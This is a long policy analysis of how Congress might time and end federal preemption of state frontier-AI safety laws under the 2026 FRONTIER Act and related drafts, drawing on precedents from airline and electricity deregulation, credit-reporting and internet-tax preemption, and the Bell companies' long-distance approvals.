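If state law ends at enactment, companies get what they want from preemption on the first day. After that, a late rule does them no harm, and a lawsuit that overturned the rule could leave them with no duties. They have reason to ask for long comment periods and longer phase-ins. The agency is under little pressure beyond its statutory deadline, and when an agency misses one, courts usually set a new schedule. Some developers would still want the rules finished, because they already publish detailed frameworks and want their competitors to have to match them.

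If state law lasts until companies must obey the federal rule, industry has a reason to help the agency finish it. Companies would also be more hesitant to sue, because overturning the rule would bring back the state duties. People who prefer the state laws would instead have the incentive to delay, and advocacy groups could challenge a federal rule partly to keep California's law in force. An administration that dislikes state laws would have a reason to quickly issue a rule that requires little. The July bill guards against an empty rule by listing the topics that the framework regulations must address, but it does not specify how demanding the regulations must be.

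If state authority ends only when the agency finds the federal program adequate, a minimal rule won't be enough, provided the agency judges honestly. Companies then have an interest in federal rules good enough to pass. But the agency would be judging its own work and might face White House pressure to approve it, so the outside study matters more than the finding. Opponents of preemption would also have a reason to portray any federal program as inadequate for as long as they could.

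Under the chemicals law, states regain their paused powers when the agency's deadline passes, so delay by the agency hurts industry. That should make companies press for a well-funded agency. The EPA still did not finish its evaluations on time, most likely because it had too much work for its staff.

An opt-out window puts pressure on everyone until it closes. If Commerce has not finished its rules by the deadline, state legislators must decide whether to give up their own law without knowing what will replace it, and the cautious ones will keep it. Industry would therefore want the rules out early. After the deadline, the states that stayed in have no further leverage, so phase-ins and extensions become attractive again.

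The three laws above with rulemaking or study deadlines suggest that Congress should plan for agencies to be late, whichever trigger it chooses. The Department of Agriculture missed its deadline by almost five months, the FDA by two and the EPA by 18. The FDA was late despite a default that penalized delay. The deadlines were two to three and a half years, or four to seven times the 180 days in the July bill. Three cases are a small sample, and they differ in difficulty.

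Commerce would also start with less. Lori Trahan's office counts three rulemakings with a 180-day deadline, all of which require public notice and comment. A new under secretary for AI security would run them, and the bill saves some time by not requiring Senate confirmation for that official. But White House review of a significant rule can take up to 90 days before the proposal and up to 90 more before the final version. The department could shorten the process with an interim rule, which takes effect before public comment, if it could persuade a court that it had good cause.

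The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would set a tighter deadline. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write the rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In the example above, the rules would be due on May 30, 2027. A 90-day deadline halves the planned gap but is easier to miss. Lieu said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", which leaves open whether the standard has to be working or only enacted.

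### Writing the trigger

The safest approach for the public is to end each state duty separately, on the day the matching federal duty begins to apply. Congress could provide that a state requirement on a covered subject ceases to apply to a developer "on the date on which that developer must first comply with the corresponding requirement of this Act". Under the July bill's timetable, state incident reporting duties would end around August 2027 and state framework duties in March 2028. The Illinois audit requirement would apply for only two months before the federal one replaced it. To avoid that waste, Congress could let an audit begun under one law count under the other.

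Two additions to the clause would address the problems that arose on the railroads. It should state that a decision not to regulate, or to withdraw a proposal, does not displace state law. It should also provide that state duties resume if a court strikes down the federal requirement or an agency suspends it. The second addition matters because the federal disclosure duties could face First Amendment challenges. Courts usually try to save the rest of a statute when they strike down one part, so the preemption clause might remain in force without the duties that justified it. The state laws would be open to the same challenge, but a ruling against the federal duties might rest on a feature the state laws lack.

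Congress could avoid the gap in incident reporting without delaying preemption. Until Commerce opened its own channel, a developer could satisfy the federal duty by sending its reports to the office in California, New York or Illinois that already receives them. Commerce could also study those reports while it designed its own form.

Industry's best objection is that an open-ended trigger gives companies no certainty, because state duties would last as long as Commerce was late and more states could add their own in the meantime. The chemicals law suggests a trade in which Congress could freeze new state frontier laws on the three subjects from the day of enactment, let the existing ones run until the federal duties begin, and lift the freeze if Commerce missed its deadline. Companies would know they faced no more than the existing state acts through the summer of 2027, and they would have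 a strong reason to want the rules finished by August 28.

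## Timetables, market-share tests and expiry dates

A trigger determines when state authority ends, but Congress must also decide whether that authority returns and how quickly older rules phase out. The House sponsors' June 2026 draft would have returned power to the states after three years, while their July bill has no end date for preemption. Congress and the states have written such timetables before, for airlines, electricity, credit reports and internet taxes, and some held up much better than others.

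### Airlines: dates without conditions

Before 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and what they could charge. It had not admitted a new major carrier since 1938. California and Texas regulated flights inside their own borders more loosely, and fares there were far lower than on interstate routes of similar length. That contrast helped persuade Congress to remove the controls, which the Airline Deregulation Act did in stages:

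| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| October 24, 1978 | State control of airline rates, routes and services |
| December 31, 1981 | Federal control of routes |
| January 1, 1983 | Federal control of fares |
| January 1, 1985 | The Civil Aeronautics Board |

States lost their power on the first day, but there was no regulatory gap because the board kept its own powers for at least three more years. During that time, the act let each airline add one new route a year without the board's approval and set fares anywhere from 50 percent below to 5 percent above a standard level. The board moved faster than the act required and was approving most route applications well before 1981.

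These dates held because they did not depend on an official finding that competition was working, which an airline could have challenged or the board could have postponed. The board also could not extend its own existence.

The timetable left a gap because the 1978 act did not clearly give anyone else the board's job of policing unfair and deceptive practices by airlines. Congress passed a second law in October 1984, less than three months before the board closed, to move that job to the Department of Transportation. States could not have taken over the job, as *Morales* later confirmed for misleading fare advertisements. If Congress had missed the gap, passengers could have lost a protection that nobody meant to remove.

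Airfares fell after deregulation. The GAO reported in 1996 that the average fare per passenger mile, adjusted for inflation, dropped between 1979 and 1994 by about 9 percent at airports serving small communities, 11 percent at medium-sized ones and 8 percent at large ones. Fares rose in some cities in the Southeast and Appalachia. Fares had also been falling before 1978, as jets became cheaper to run, so the act did not cause the whole drop. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1995 that passengers paid about a fifth less than they would have under continued regulation.

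New airlines entered the market quickly, and most did not last. People Express started flying in 1981, became one of the country's largest carriers within five years, and sold itself to a rival's parent company in 1986 when it was running out of money. Government decisions contributed to the consolidation that followed. The Department of Transportation took over the board's power over mergers and held it until the end of 1988. In 1986 it approved two mergers, Northwest with Republic and TWA with Ozark, over the Justice Department's objections. Each merger combined two airlines that had competed from the same hub city. The eight largest airlines carried about four-fifths of domestic traffic before the act and about nine-tenths by 1990.

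The act made no provision for this, since its dates applied whether or not competition was healthy. Congress could accept that because it left safety regulation with a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration. A similar timetable for frontier AI would remove the safety rules themselves.

### Electricity: California's frozen price

California's 1996 electricity law, which opened the state's market to competing suppliers in 1998, set both a date and a measured condition for ending a freeze on retail rates. The three big private utilities were still paying for expensive nuclear plants and long-term contracts that cheaper competitors would make unprofitable, and the law let them recover these "stranded costs" from customers before the freeze ended. Rates stayed at their June 1996 level, with a 10 percent cut for homes and small businesses, until March 31, 2002, or until a utility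 had recovered its stranded costs, whichever came first.

The utilities had sold many of their own plants and had to buy most of their power on a short-term market. They kept whatever remained of the frozen rate after paying for that power, which helped them only while power was cheap. Suppose the frozen rate is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 4 cents of it pays for wires and other fixed charges:

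| | Wholesale power at 3 cents | Wholesale power at 30 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen retail rate | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Wires and other charges | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| Utility's gain or loss per kilowatt-hour | 3-cent gain | 24-cent loss |
| One home using 500 kilowatt-hours a month | $15 gain | $120 loss |
| Four million such homes | $60 million gain a month | $480 million loss a month |

The retail rate is invented, but the two wholesale prices are close to the California averages for December 1999 and December 2000. A dry year had cut hydroelectric supply across the West, natural gas had become expensive, and the state had built few new plants. Federal investigators later found that traders at Enron and other firms had also manipulated the market. Because retail prices could not rise, most customers had no reason to use less.

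San Diego's utility recovered its stranded costs in mid-1999, so its rate freeze ended early. In the summer of 2000 its customers paid the wholesale price, and many of their bills at least doubled. The freeze had ended on the measured condition set in the law, but voters would not tolerate the result, and the legislature capped their rates in September.

The other two utilities, PG&E and Southern California Edison, stayed under the freeze and ran out of credit. The state's grid operator ordered rolling blackouts in January 2001, and the state began buying electricity with public money. Regulators raised retail rates that winter and spring, but too late for PG&E, which filed for bankruptcy on April 6 with about $9 billion in unrecovered power costs. In September the state suspended customers' right to switch to a new supplier, ending the competition the law was meant to create.

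Divided authority made the crisis harder to stop. California set retail prices and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversaw wholesale prices, but neither acted quickly enough to bring the utilities' revenue in line with their costs. The Commission did not impose effective limits on wholesale prices across the West until June 2001. The utilities sued, arguing that federally regulated wholesale prices preempted the state's freeze on retail prices.

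### Electricity: Texas's price to beat

Texas opened its market on January 1, 2002, with a different transitional price. Each incumbent utility's retail arm had to charge homes and small businesses a "price to beat", which started 6 percent below its 1999 rates, adjusted for fuel. It could not charge less for three years or until competitors served 40 percent of the electricity used by that class of customer, whichever came first, so newcomers knew what price they had to undercut. The incumbent could then offer lower prices, but it had to keep the price to beat available until January 1, 2007.

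California's rate was frozen, but an incumbent could ask regulators up to twice a year to raise the price to beat if natural gas became more expensive. In the example above, this would have passed much of the jump in wholesale costs on to customers within months, and the utility would have survived. Customers bore the risk instead, and the price to beat rose steeply with gas prices through 2005. Households that never switched supplier often paid more than those that did.

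The share test and the date both proved useful. TXU, the Dallas-based utility, had lost 40 percent of its small-business load by December 2003, a year before the date. Without the share test, Texas would have kept protecting newcomers from competition in a market where they were already doing well. Only about a fifth of households had left the incumbents by late 2004, so the date ended the restriction for them. Otherwise Texas would have barred the incumbents from cutting household prices for years longer.

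The thresholds in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act are harder to adjust than the price to beat. Under the text posted by the U.S. House of Representatives, a new under secretary for AI security must review the bill's computing, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, aiming to cover the developers whose work poses catastrophic risk, but may only raise them. If better training methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the department could not lower the computing threshold to cover it.

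Raising a threshold could also free some developers from both federal duties and new state duties on the same subjects. Developers that fell below the new level would no longer have federal duties, but the bill's preemption clause would still shield them from the state duties because it covers AI developers of any size. Congress could prevent this by letting the official move the thresholds in either direction and by ending preemption for any developer that the federal duties no longer cover.

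### Preemption with an end date

Airline and electricity regulation offer examples of how to phase out old controls. Congress has also set end dates for preemption itself, most notably for credit reports and internet taxes.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates the companies that compile people's credit histories. In 1996 Congress barred states from regulating several subjects the act covered, such as how quickly a credit bureau must investigate a disputed entry and how a bank may share customer data with its affiliates. Part of this bar was due to expire on January 1, 2004.

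Even then, the old state laws would not have taken effect again. The lapse would have allowed only state laws that were enacted after that date, gave consumers greater protection, and declared that they were meant to supplement the federal act.

Lenders and credit bureaus wanted the bar to continue, and the approaching date gave consumer groups bargaining power. On December 4, 2003, four weeks before the deadline, President George W. Bush signed a law that removed the end date. In return, consumers got a free credit report each year from each national bureau, and victims of identity theft got new protections. Consumers gained from the trade, but states permanently lost their leverage because the new law set no later date. California had passed a financial privacy law that August, partly to restrict sharing among affiliates. In 2005, a federal appeals court held that federal law preempted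 at least some of those restrictions.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years. Congress let the ban lapse for about five weeks in 2001 and for thirteen months in 2003 and 2004, but each time it renewed the ban retroactively to cover the lapse. It extended the ban for seven years in 2007, then several times for short periods from 2014. In February 2016 President Obama signed a trade bill that made the ban permanent.

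States that already taxed internet access before October 1998 could keep doing so. Seven of them, including Texas and Ohio, still did in 2016, and the permanent law gave them until June 30, 2020, to stop. The original three-year ban, which exempted existing taxes, had become a permanent ban with no exceptions. Still, the affected states had more than four years to adjust their budgets, and the fixed cutoff date left less room for argument than the July AI bill's phrase "new substantive obligations". An AI law could phase out protection for existing state acts in the same way.

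Temporary preemption lasted in these two cases, but other temporary limits on state law have ended on time. The Y2K Act of 1999 restricted lawsuits over computer failures caused by the date change, including suits under state law, and covered only failures before January 1, 2003. No company needed it afterward. The pause in the chemicals law ends automatically when the Environmental Protection Agency misses its deadline, as it did in 2023. These examples suggest that preemption ends when its purpose disappears or when the statute returns power to the states without another vote. It tends to survive when an industry still benefits and can ask Congress for an extension.

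That pattern would probably hold for AI. When the ban was due to end, developers would still be selling the same models in every state and would have built their compliance systems around a single rulebook. An extension would also cost the Treasury little. But credit reporting and internet access taxes were narrow subjects that Congress understood fairly well, and a serious AI incident could make an extension politically impossible. Two cases are too few to estimate the odds, but a legislator voting for a three-year ban should be willing to accept its scope for much longer.

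Federal safety duties have less reliable defenders. A federal program to secure chemical plants against terrorists began in 2006 with a three-year limit, and Congress renewed it repeatedly. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the program lapsed. Inspectors lost their authority over thousands of high-risk plants. The ten-year federal ban on certain semiautomatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because its opponents did not want to renew it. State bans on such weapons remained in force because the federal law had not displaced them.

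### How long AI preemption would last

The proposals have become shorter since 2025, except for the bill that the sponsors actually introduced:

| Proposal | Length of preemption | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | 10 years | None |
| Blackburn and Cruz deal, June 2025 | 5 years | None |
| Dean Ball, 2025 | 3 years | Mandatory transparency rules |
| House draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed audits, also for 3 years |
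| Charlie Bullock's suggestion, 2025 | 2 years | Rules matching the preempted subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No end date | Similar duties with no end date |

Ball, a former White House AI adviser, proposed requiring developers to follow transparency rules slightly stronger than the states' own. In return, federal law would displace state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Bullock called this about the right balance, but he thought the mental health category too broad and feared that even a three-year ban might be too long. He suggested that a two-year ban covering only narrow kinds of state law might be short enough to let Congress and the states keep revising who regulates what.

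The June draft paired federal duties for developers with a freeze on state laws, and both would have expired after three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports the three-year limit on sections 111 and 112, which contain the main duties. The freeze would end with them unless Congress renewed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that CAISI, the federal center that would license auditors and receive incident reports, would lose its statutory powers on the same schedule. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center in fiscal years 2027 to 2029.

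The text of the July bill, H.R. 9925, sets no end date for its preemption clause, section 9(b), or for its sections on audits and emergency orders. The only expiry dates in it are for individual emergency orders. The section-by-section summary from Lori Trahan's office doesn't mention a sunset either. Keith gives a different account, in which Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, criticized a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act" at the December panel.

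The report most likely mixed up the two texts. Broadband Breakfast reports that Fiefia signed the state legislators' June letter against the draft's three-year freeze. The sponsors then divided the draft among several bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) places the three-year limit in Title I of the original draft and treats the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill. Jay Obernolte told a conference in September that the pieces could be combined again for a floor vote. If that happened, the drafters would need to choose between a temporary clause and a permanent one, because the two texts would preempt some of the same state laws for different lengths of time.

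Dropping the sunset changed the bargain more than the public debate reflects. The July clause is narrower than the June one, so it takes fewer powers from the states, but it takes them indefinitely. Restoring them would require a new act of Congress, either signed by the president or passed over a veto. A missing sunset would matter much less under Trahan's November revision, because stronger state laws would remain in force.

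### When the clock should start

A two-year limit on preemption could expire before anyone had learned much from the federal system. Suppose again that the July bill became law on March 1, 2027, this time with a two-year sunset on preemption, and that Commerce met its deadlines. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor by August 28, 2028, and the first assessment would be due within six months. Preemption would end on March 1, 2029, within days of that deadline.

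Congress would also have little time to decide, because the Congress and president elected in November 2028 would take office in January 2029, less than two months before the deadline. With a three-year limit, Congress could read three rounds of assessments by the end of February 2030, along with two or three annual GAO reports on the auditors and three annual Commerce summaries of safety incidents. That would be much better evidence, but states would have waited another year for their powers.

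Measuring the period from the day the federal duties begin would solve part of this problem. A two-year ban on state framework rules that began with the federal framework duty in March 2028 would last until March 2030 and still give Congress two years of experience to judge. This works best with the duty-by-duty trigger, because state law would remain in force until the matching federal duty began. If state law instead ended at enactment, each month of agency delay would lengthen the ban, so the clause would also need a fixed outer date, like the one Texas attached to its 40 percent test.

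### What happens at expiry

When a federal ban ends, the old state laws usually take effect again without another vote. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a Louisiana insolvency law suspended by a federal bankruptcy act applied again after Congress repealed that act, even though the state legislature had not reenacted the law. California's SB 53 should revive in the same way, since it exempts developers only "to the extent" that federal law preempts it. Congress can instead require states to pass new laws, as it did for credit reporting. Drafters should state in the federal AI law whether the old state laws will revive.

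Who then has to follow what depends on whether the federal duties expire too:

| What expires | Federal duties | California, New York and Illinois | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption and duties together (June draft) | End | Old laws probably revive | May legislate, but most have no frontier law |
| Preemption only | Continue | Old laws apply as well | May add to the federal rules |
| Duties only | End | Laws remain displaced | Remain barred |
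| Neither (July bill) | Continue | Laws remain displaced, if the clause covers them | Remain barred |

Under the June draft, the three state acts would again serve as the national standard the day after expiry. That would avoid a complete gap, but the return to state law would not be smooth. State offices might have lost the staff who read incident reports, and companies would have to register again in New York and Illinois. CAISI could remain an ordinary Commerce office, as it is now, but would have no legal power to require reports or oversee auditors.

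The revived laws would also be old, with a computing threshold that legislators chose in 2025 and 2026. The June draft would have barred states from "establishing" a covered law during the freeze, so they could not have prepared replacements. Congress could instead let states adopt and amend laws at any time, as long as none takes effect before the freeze ends. It should also bar states from penalizing companies for conduct that federal law protected during the freeze, and give developers perhaps 90 days' notice before state duties resume.

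Letting only the preemption expire suits legislators who think a uniform rule is useful mainly while the federal system gets started. Companies would dislike it because, after years of following the federal rules, they would face state rules as well. They would have good reason to ask for an extension, as the credit bureaus did in 2003, and supporters of stronger safety duties could demand concessions in return.

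Under the June design, developers would risk the return of state rules at expiry, and safety advocates would risk losing the licensed audits, which no state requires. Those risks might push the two sides to a deal before the deadline, but the law might still lapse, because support for renewal does not guarantee a vote, as the lapse of the chemical plant rules showed. Political objections had also held up long-term renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, which the June draft would have extended.

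Without a sunset, both the federal duties and the preemption stay in place unless Congress acts. For the July bill, this protects the audits from an accidental lapse but gives Congress no deadline for updating the rules. A better arrangement would make the duties permanent and let only the preemption expire. Companies that wanted to keep a single national standard would have to ask Congress to renew it, and states would regain their powers if Congress failed to act.

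The worst result could come from a careless extension. Lawmakers renewing the June bargain in an unrelated spending bill might extend the preemption but omit the duties, or extend the two to different dates, which would open a regulatory gap until Congress noticed and agreed on a correction. The original act could guard against this by providing that the preemption of any state requirement has effect only while the corresponding federal requirement is in force. A later Congress could still repeal that provision, but it would have to do so deliberately.

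## Relief that companies must earn: the Bell companies and long distance

Congress made the Bell telephone companies earn relief, whereas the timetables for airlines and electricity gave it on a set date or when a market reached a set point, regardless of how any one company behaved. Under section 271 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a Bell company could sell long-distance service to its own local customers only after it had opened its local network to competitors, and it had to prove this separately in each state. The Bells needed almost eight years to win approval in all their states. Three months after the last approval, a court threw out the rules that most of their new competitors relied on.

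### A ban left over from the break-up of AT&T

Before 1984, AT&T provided about 80 percent of the country's local telephone service, almost all of its long-distance service and most of the equipment. An antitrust settlement then split the local business into seven regional Bell companies and left AT&T with long distance and manufacturing. The settlement also divided the country into zones and barred the Bells from carrying calls between them. Hausman, Leonard and Sidak, in *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers?*, trace this ban to a "quarantine theory", which held that a company with a local monopoly might use its profits to subsidize its other businesses and give rival long-distance carriers worse connections than it gave itself.

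The 1996 act replaced the settlement but kept the long-distance ban on each Bell company until it qualified for release. It also required established local companies to connect with competitors, lease them parts of the network at cost-based rates, and sell them services wholesale. A newcomer could build its own network, lease the Bell's, or resell the Bell's service. The act also added section 253, the ban on state barriers to entry.

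The Bells had good reason to carry out these duties slowly, since they lost a customer whenever a competitor gained one. Long distance was their reward for cooperating. Oram (1999) reports that one FCC commissioner called it the "carrot".

*Conditioning the Bells' Entry Into Long Distance* (Schwartz 1999) sets out the economic case for this bargain. Schwartz, then an economist at the Justice Department, argued that requiring the Bells to share their networks would not work well on its own, because sharing takes new ordering systems and daily cooperation, and regulators had no record of what was feasible or how fast. A Bell already selling long distance would also gain more from obstructing local competitors, because many customers wanted one company for all their calls and the Bell would be the only one able to offer that. Schwartz thought the delay in long distance was worth accepting because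 the local market had far less competition and about twice the revenue, not counting the connection fees that long-distance carriers paid the Bells.

### The steps in an application

A Bell company could sell long distance outside its own region at once. To sell it inside the region, the company had to apply to the FCC state by state. It first needed a state-approved agreement with a competitor that served homes and businesses mainly over the competitor's own lines. If no competitor had asked for an agreement, the Bell company could rely on a published offer instead.

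It then had to satisfy a checklist of 14 items, which govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications* reproduces with the rest of the statute:

- **The network:** interconnection; access to network elements; access to poles and ducts; the line to the customer's premises; transport between switches; and switching.
- **Services for the competitor's customers:** 911, directory assistance and operators; white-pages listings; telephone numbers; and the databases that route calls.
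- **Changing companies:** keeping the same number, and dialing without extra digits.
- **Payment:** compensation for completing each other's calls, and wholesale terms for resale.

The FCC could not add to this list or relax it. For each item, it asked whether the Bell company served competitors as well as it served itself or, where the company provided itself nothing comparable, whether an efficient competitor had a meaningful chance to compete.

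The FCC had to consult the state's utility commission on whether the company met the checklist. The law did not say how much weight the commission's opinion should get, so the FCC gave more weight to commissions that had investigated thoroughly. The FCC also had to consult the U.S. attorney general, who could evaluate the application under any standard. The law required the FCC to give that evaluation "substantial weight" but did not make it binding. The Justice Department chose to ask whether the local market was "fully and irreversibly open" to all three kinds of competitor.

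The company also had to run its long-distance business through a separate affiliate with its own officers, employees and books. The affiliate had to deal with the local company at arm's length, and every two years the company had to pay for an independent audit of the arrangement. These rules lasted three years after approval unless the FCC extended them.

Finally, the FCC had to find that approval served the public interest. Congress had rejected an amendment that would have made meeting the checklist enough for approval. The FCC had 90 days to decide.

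### Five refusals, then New York

The FCC refused the first five applications it decided: Oklahoma, Michigan and South Carolina in 1997, and Louisiana twice in 1998. The applicants were far from meeting the standard. In its second Louisiana application, BellSouth reported leasing 107 customer lines to competitors. It had also left some dealings with its long-distance affiliate off the public record, and the discrepancies came to 7.3 percent of their value.

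Meanwhile, the Bells were trying to escape the conditions. SBC, the Texas-based Bell company, argued that section 271 unconstitutionally punished companies that Congress had singled out. A federal judge agreed at the end of 1997, but an appeals court reversed in September 1998. Critics took the refusals as proof that Congress or the FCC had made the conditions too strict. Schwartz answered that relaxing them would reward the companies for holding out, and that the companies would find the terms more attractive as competitors took their large business customers. The first approval came fifteen months after SBC lost its appeal, which fits this argument but does not prove it.

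The successful applicant was Bell Atlantic, which served New York and later became Verizon. The state commission began reviewing its draft application in February 1997. In July, a state judge found that the company had not shown that its services for competitors were ready for commercial use. In April 1998, Bell Atlantic agreed to an outside test of its ordering systems. The accounting firm KPMG posed as a competitor and placed orders through software that Hewlett-Packard had built for the test. KPMG found numerous faults and tested again after Bell Atlantic fixed them. In its final report, in August 1999, KPMG concluded that the systems could handle the expected volume of orders.

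The state commission then recommended approval. The Justice Department thought the company had done most of the work but still fell short in leasing lines and in processing orders, some of which staff handled by hand and with errors. The department wanted these problems fixed before approval and told the FCC it could properly refuse the application.

The FCC approved the application on December 21, 1999. Its order, *Application by Bell Atlantic New York for Authorization Under Section 271* (1999), accepts the company's estimate that competitors served at least 1.1 million lines in the state. Only about a fifth of these were residential. AT&T and others argued that such limited competition showed the market was still closed. The FCC replied that Congress had declined to set a market-share test, and that the question was whether the company had opened its market to competitors, regardless of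 how many had entered.

That was a sensible choice because a Bell controls its own conduct but not its rivals' investments. Under a share test like the 40 percent rule in Texas's electricity law, AT&T could have delayed Bell Atlantic's entry into long distance by staying out of local service. But conduct is harder to judge than a share, and judging it took a state investigation of two and a half years.

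Approvals then spread slowly. The table combines the FCC's list of every application, *BOC Authorization to Provide In-region, InterLATA Services Under Sections 271 and 272*, with filing dates from the Department of Justice's *Evaluation Of Section 271 Applications*.

| Approval | States | Time since the act | Earlier applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 1999 | New York | 3 years 10 months | None |
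| June 2000 | Texas | 4 years 4 months | 1 withdrawn |
| Jan. 2001 | Kansas, Oklahoma | 4 years 11 months | Oklahoma: 1 refused |
| April 2001 | Massachusetts | 5 years 2 months | 1 withdrawn |
| July 2001 | Connecticut | 5 years 5 months | None |
| Sept. 2001 | Pennsylvania | 5 years 7 months | None |
| Nov. 2001 | Arkansas, Missouri | 5 years 9 months | Missouri: 1 withdrawn |
| Feb. 2002 | Rhode Island | 6 years | None |
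| April 2002 | Vermont | 6 years 2 months | None |
| May 2002 | Georgia, Louisiana | 6 years 3 months | Both: 1 withdrawn; Louisiana: 2 refused |
| June 2002 | Maine, New Jersey | 6 years 4 months | New Jersey: 1 withdrawn |
| Sept. 2002 | Alabama, Delaware, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, South Carolina | 6 years 7 months | South Carolina: 1 refused |
| Oct. 2002 | Virginia | 6 years 8 months | None |
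| Dec. 2002 | California, Colorado, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, Tennessee, Utah, Washington, Wyoming | 6 years 10 months | All but California, Florida and Tennessee: 1 withdrawn |
| March 2003 | District of Columbia, Maryland, West Virginia | 7 years 1 month | None |
| April 2003 | Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, South Dakota | 7 years 2 months | None |
| June 2003 | Minnesota | 7 years 4 months | None |
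| Sept. 2003 | Michigan | 7 years 7 months | 1 refused, 2 withdrawn |
| Oct. 2003 | Illinois, Indiana, Ohio, Wisconsin | 7 years 8 months | None |
| Dec. 2003 | Arizona | 7 years 9 months | None |

The FCC decided every successful application within 90 days, so most of the delay came from the states' reviews and the companies' own preparations. It rejected no applications after 1998, because companies withdrew weak ones and tried again. SBC, for example, withdrew its Texas application on April 5, 2000, and filed a new one the same day.

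Later applicants could copy New York, and states in one region could rely on tests of a shared ordering system. Competitors thought this made the process less rigorous. Channel Futures' *Rubber-Stamp Review* reports their complaint that state reviews were becoming cursory and that companies planned to file in batches. Of the 49 approvals (counting the District of Columbia as a state), 40 came in 2002 or later, including nine granted at once to Qwest, the Bell company in the West.

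### Policing the companies after approval

Once a Bell company won approval to sell long-distance service, it had less reason to help its competitors. The act therefore let the FCC order a company to correct a lapse, fine it, or suspend or revoke its approval. New York also had its own plan, under which the state measured Bell Atlantic's service to competitors in 152 ways each month and attached penalties to 122 of those measures. If Bell Atlantic missed a target, competitors received credits on their bills without having to sue. State staff recalculated the results from raw data. The company could not raise customers' rates to recover the credits.

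Bell Atlantic could lose at most $269 million a year under the plan, or 36 percent of its 1998 net return from local service in the state. MCI, a long-distance rival, argued that Bell Atlantic could gain more than $600 million a year by serving competitors badly. The state attorney general estimated the cost of complying at $495 million and wanted penalties well above that. The FCC thought $269 million was enough because the company also faced federal penalties, contract damages and antitrust suits.

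The system got its first test within weeks. Bell Atlantic began selling long distance in New York on January 5, 2000, and competitors' electronic orders were already going missing. In its order on the matter, FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Authorization Under Section 271 of the Communications Act* (2000), the agency gives the number of orders about which competitors had filed trouble reports:

| Period | Orders |
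|---|---|
| November 1999 | 33,000 |
| December 1999 | 60,000 |
| January 2000 | More than 86,000 |
| First 11 days of February 2000 | 48,000 |

Without the notices, a competitor could not tell whether a customer had been transferred or when to start billing. The FCC opened an investigation on February 7 and settled it on March 9. Bell Atlantic admitted no violation but agreed to pay the Treasury $3 million. Bell Atlantic (2000) announced a further $10 million in credits to its wholesale customers.

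The settlement also set a weekly target of 90 percent for the company's average score. If the company fell short for two weeks running, it would pay $4 million, then $8 million for a third week and $12 million for a fourth. Instead of paying, it could stop marketing long distance and signing up new customers until its score had recovered for two weeks. The FCC's letter to the company, *Bell Atlantic-New York Consent Decree* (2000), confirmed that the company had met the standards in the third through seventh weeks, and on June 20 the FCC released it from the agreement.

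Enforcement was fast, but the episode also shows the limits of testing in advance. KPMG had found the systems adequate four months before the approval. Reports of lost orders nearly doubled while the FCC was still deciding, and the failure was in the part of the business that the Justice Department had wanted fixed first.

The penalty and credits together came to $13 million, under 2 percent of the company's annual return from local service in the state. The FCC's option to stop the company from enrolling new customers was probably the more useful threat. Revoking the approval would have cut off people who had just chosen Bell Atlantic, so the company could doubt that the FCC would ever do it, whereas a freeze on new customers would have hurt only the company. The FCC does not appear to have suspended or revoked any approval.

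The separate-affiliate rules ended sooner. The FCC never extended their three-year period, so the main rules had lapsed everywhere by December 2006. In 2007 it let the companies sell long distance directly under lighter safeguards. Earlier, FCC (2004) had announced that Verizon would pay $300,000 to settle investigations into whether it had broken the separate-affiliate rules.

### Prices and competition

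GTE, a large local company, had the same duties to competitors as the Bells but could enter long distance without approval, so comparing them can help show whether the reward mattered. Schwartz cited this comparison as suggestive evidence that the conditions were working. In 2001 the economist Federico Mini studied negotiations with new entrants and found GTE less cooperative than the Bells. The companies differed in other ways too, but this is the most direct evidence that section 271 changed behavior.

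Hausman and colleagues compared New York with Pennsylvania and Texas with California, using a sample of household bills from the second half of 1999 and the second half of 2000. Bells entered long distance in New York and Texas between or during those periods, but not in Pennsylvania or California. The researchers subtracted the change in each comparison state from the change in the state with entry. Long-distance bills fell by 8 to 11 percent relative to the comparison states, and competitors' share of local service rose substantially. Local bills fell by 3 to 7 percent, which was not statistically significant.

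They attribute the lower bills to removing a second profit from the price of a call. A long-distance carrier pays a Bell a fee to reach the Bell's customers. That fee already includes a profit, and the carrier adds its own. A Bell that sells the whole call takes only one profit, so a lower price can be profitable.

The authors disclose that they had consulted for the Bell companies for years. They compare each state studied with only one other, so their estimate of the effect of Bell entry includes anything else that changed in New York but not in Pennsylvania. For example, AT&T started selling local service in New York in late 1999, and households that bought local and long-distance service from one company may have found cheaper plans. Bell entry also came first in New York and Texas because their local markets were the most open, so the same savings might not have occurred in Arizona.

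If the estimate is roughly right, it also measures what customers lost by waiting. Customers in Arizona went without the savings almost four years longer than customers in New York. Hausman and colleagues fault the FCC and the Justice Department for giving this cost little weight. But local competition rose in states where the Bells had to meet the checklist first, so the study doesn't show that unconditional entry would have done as well.

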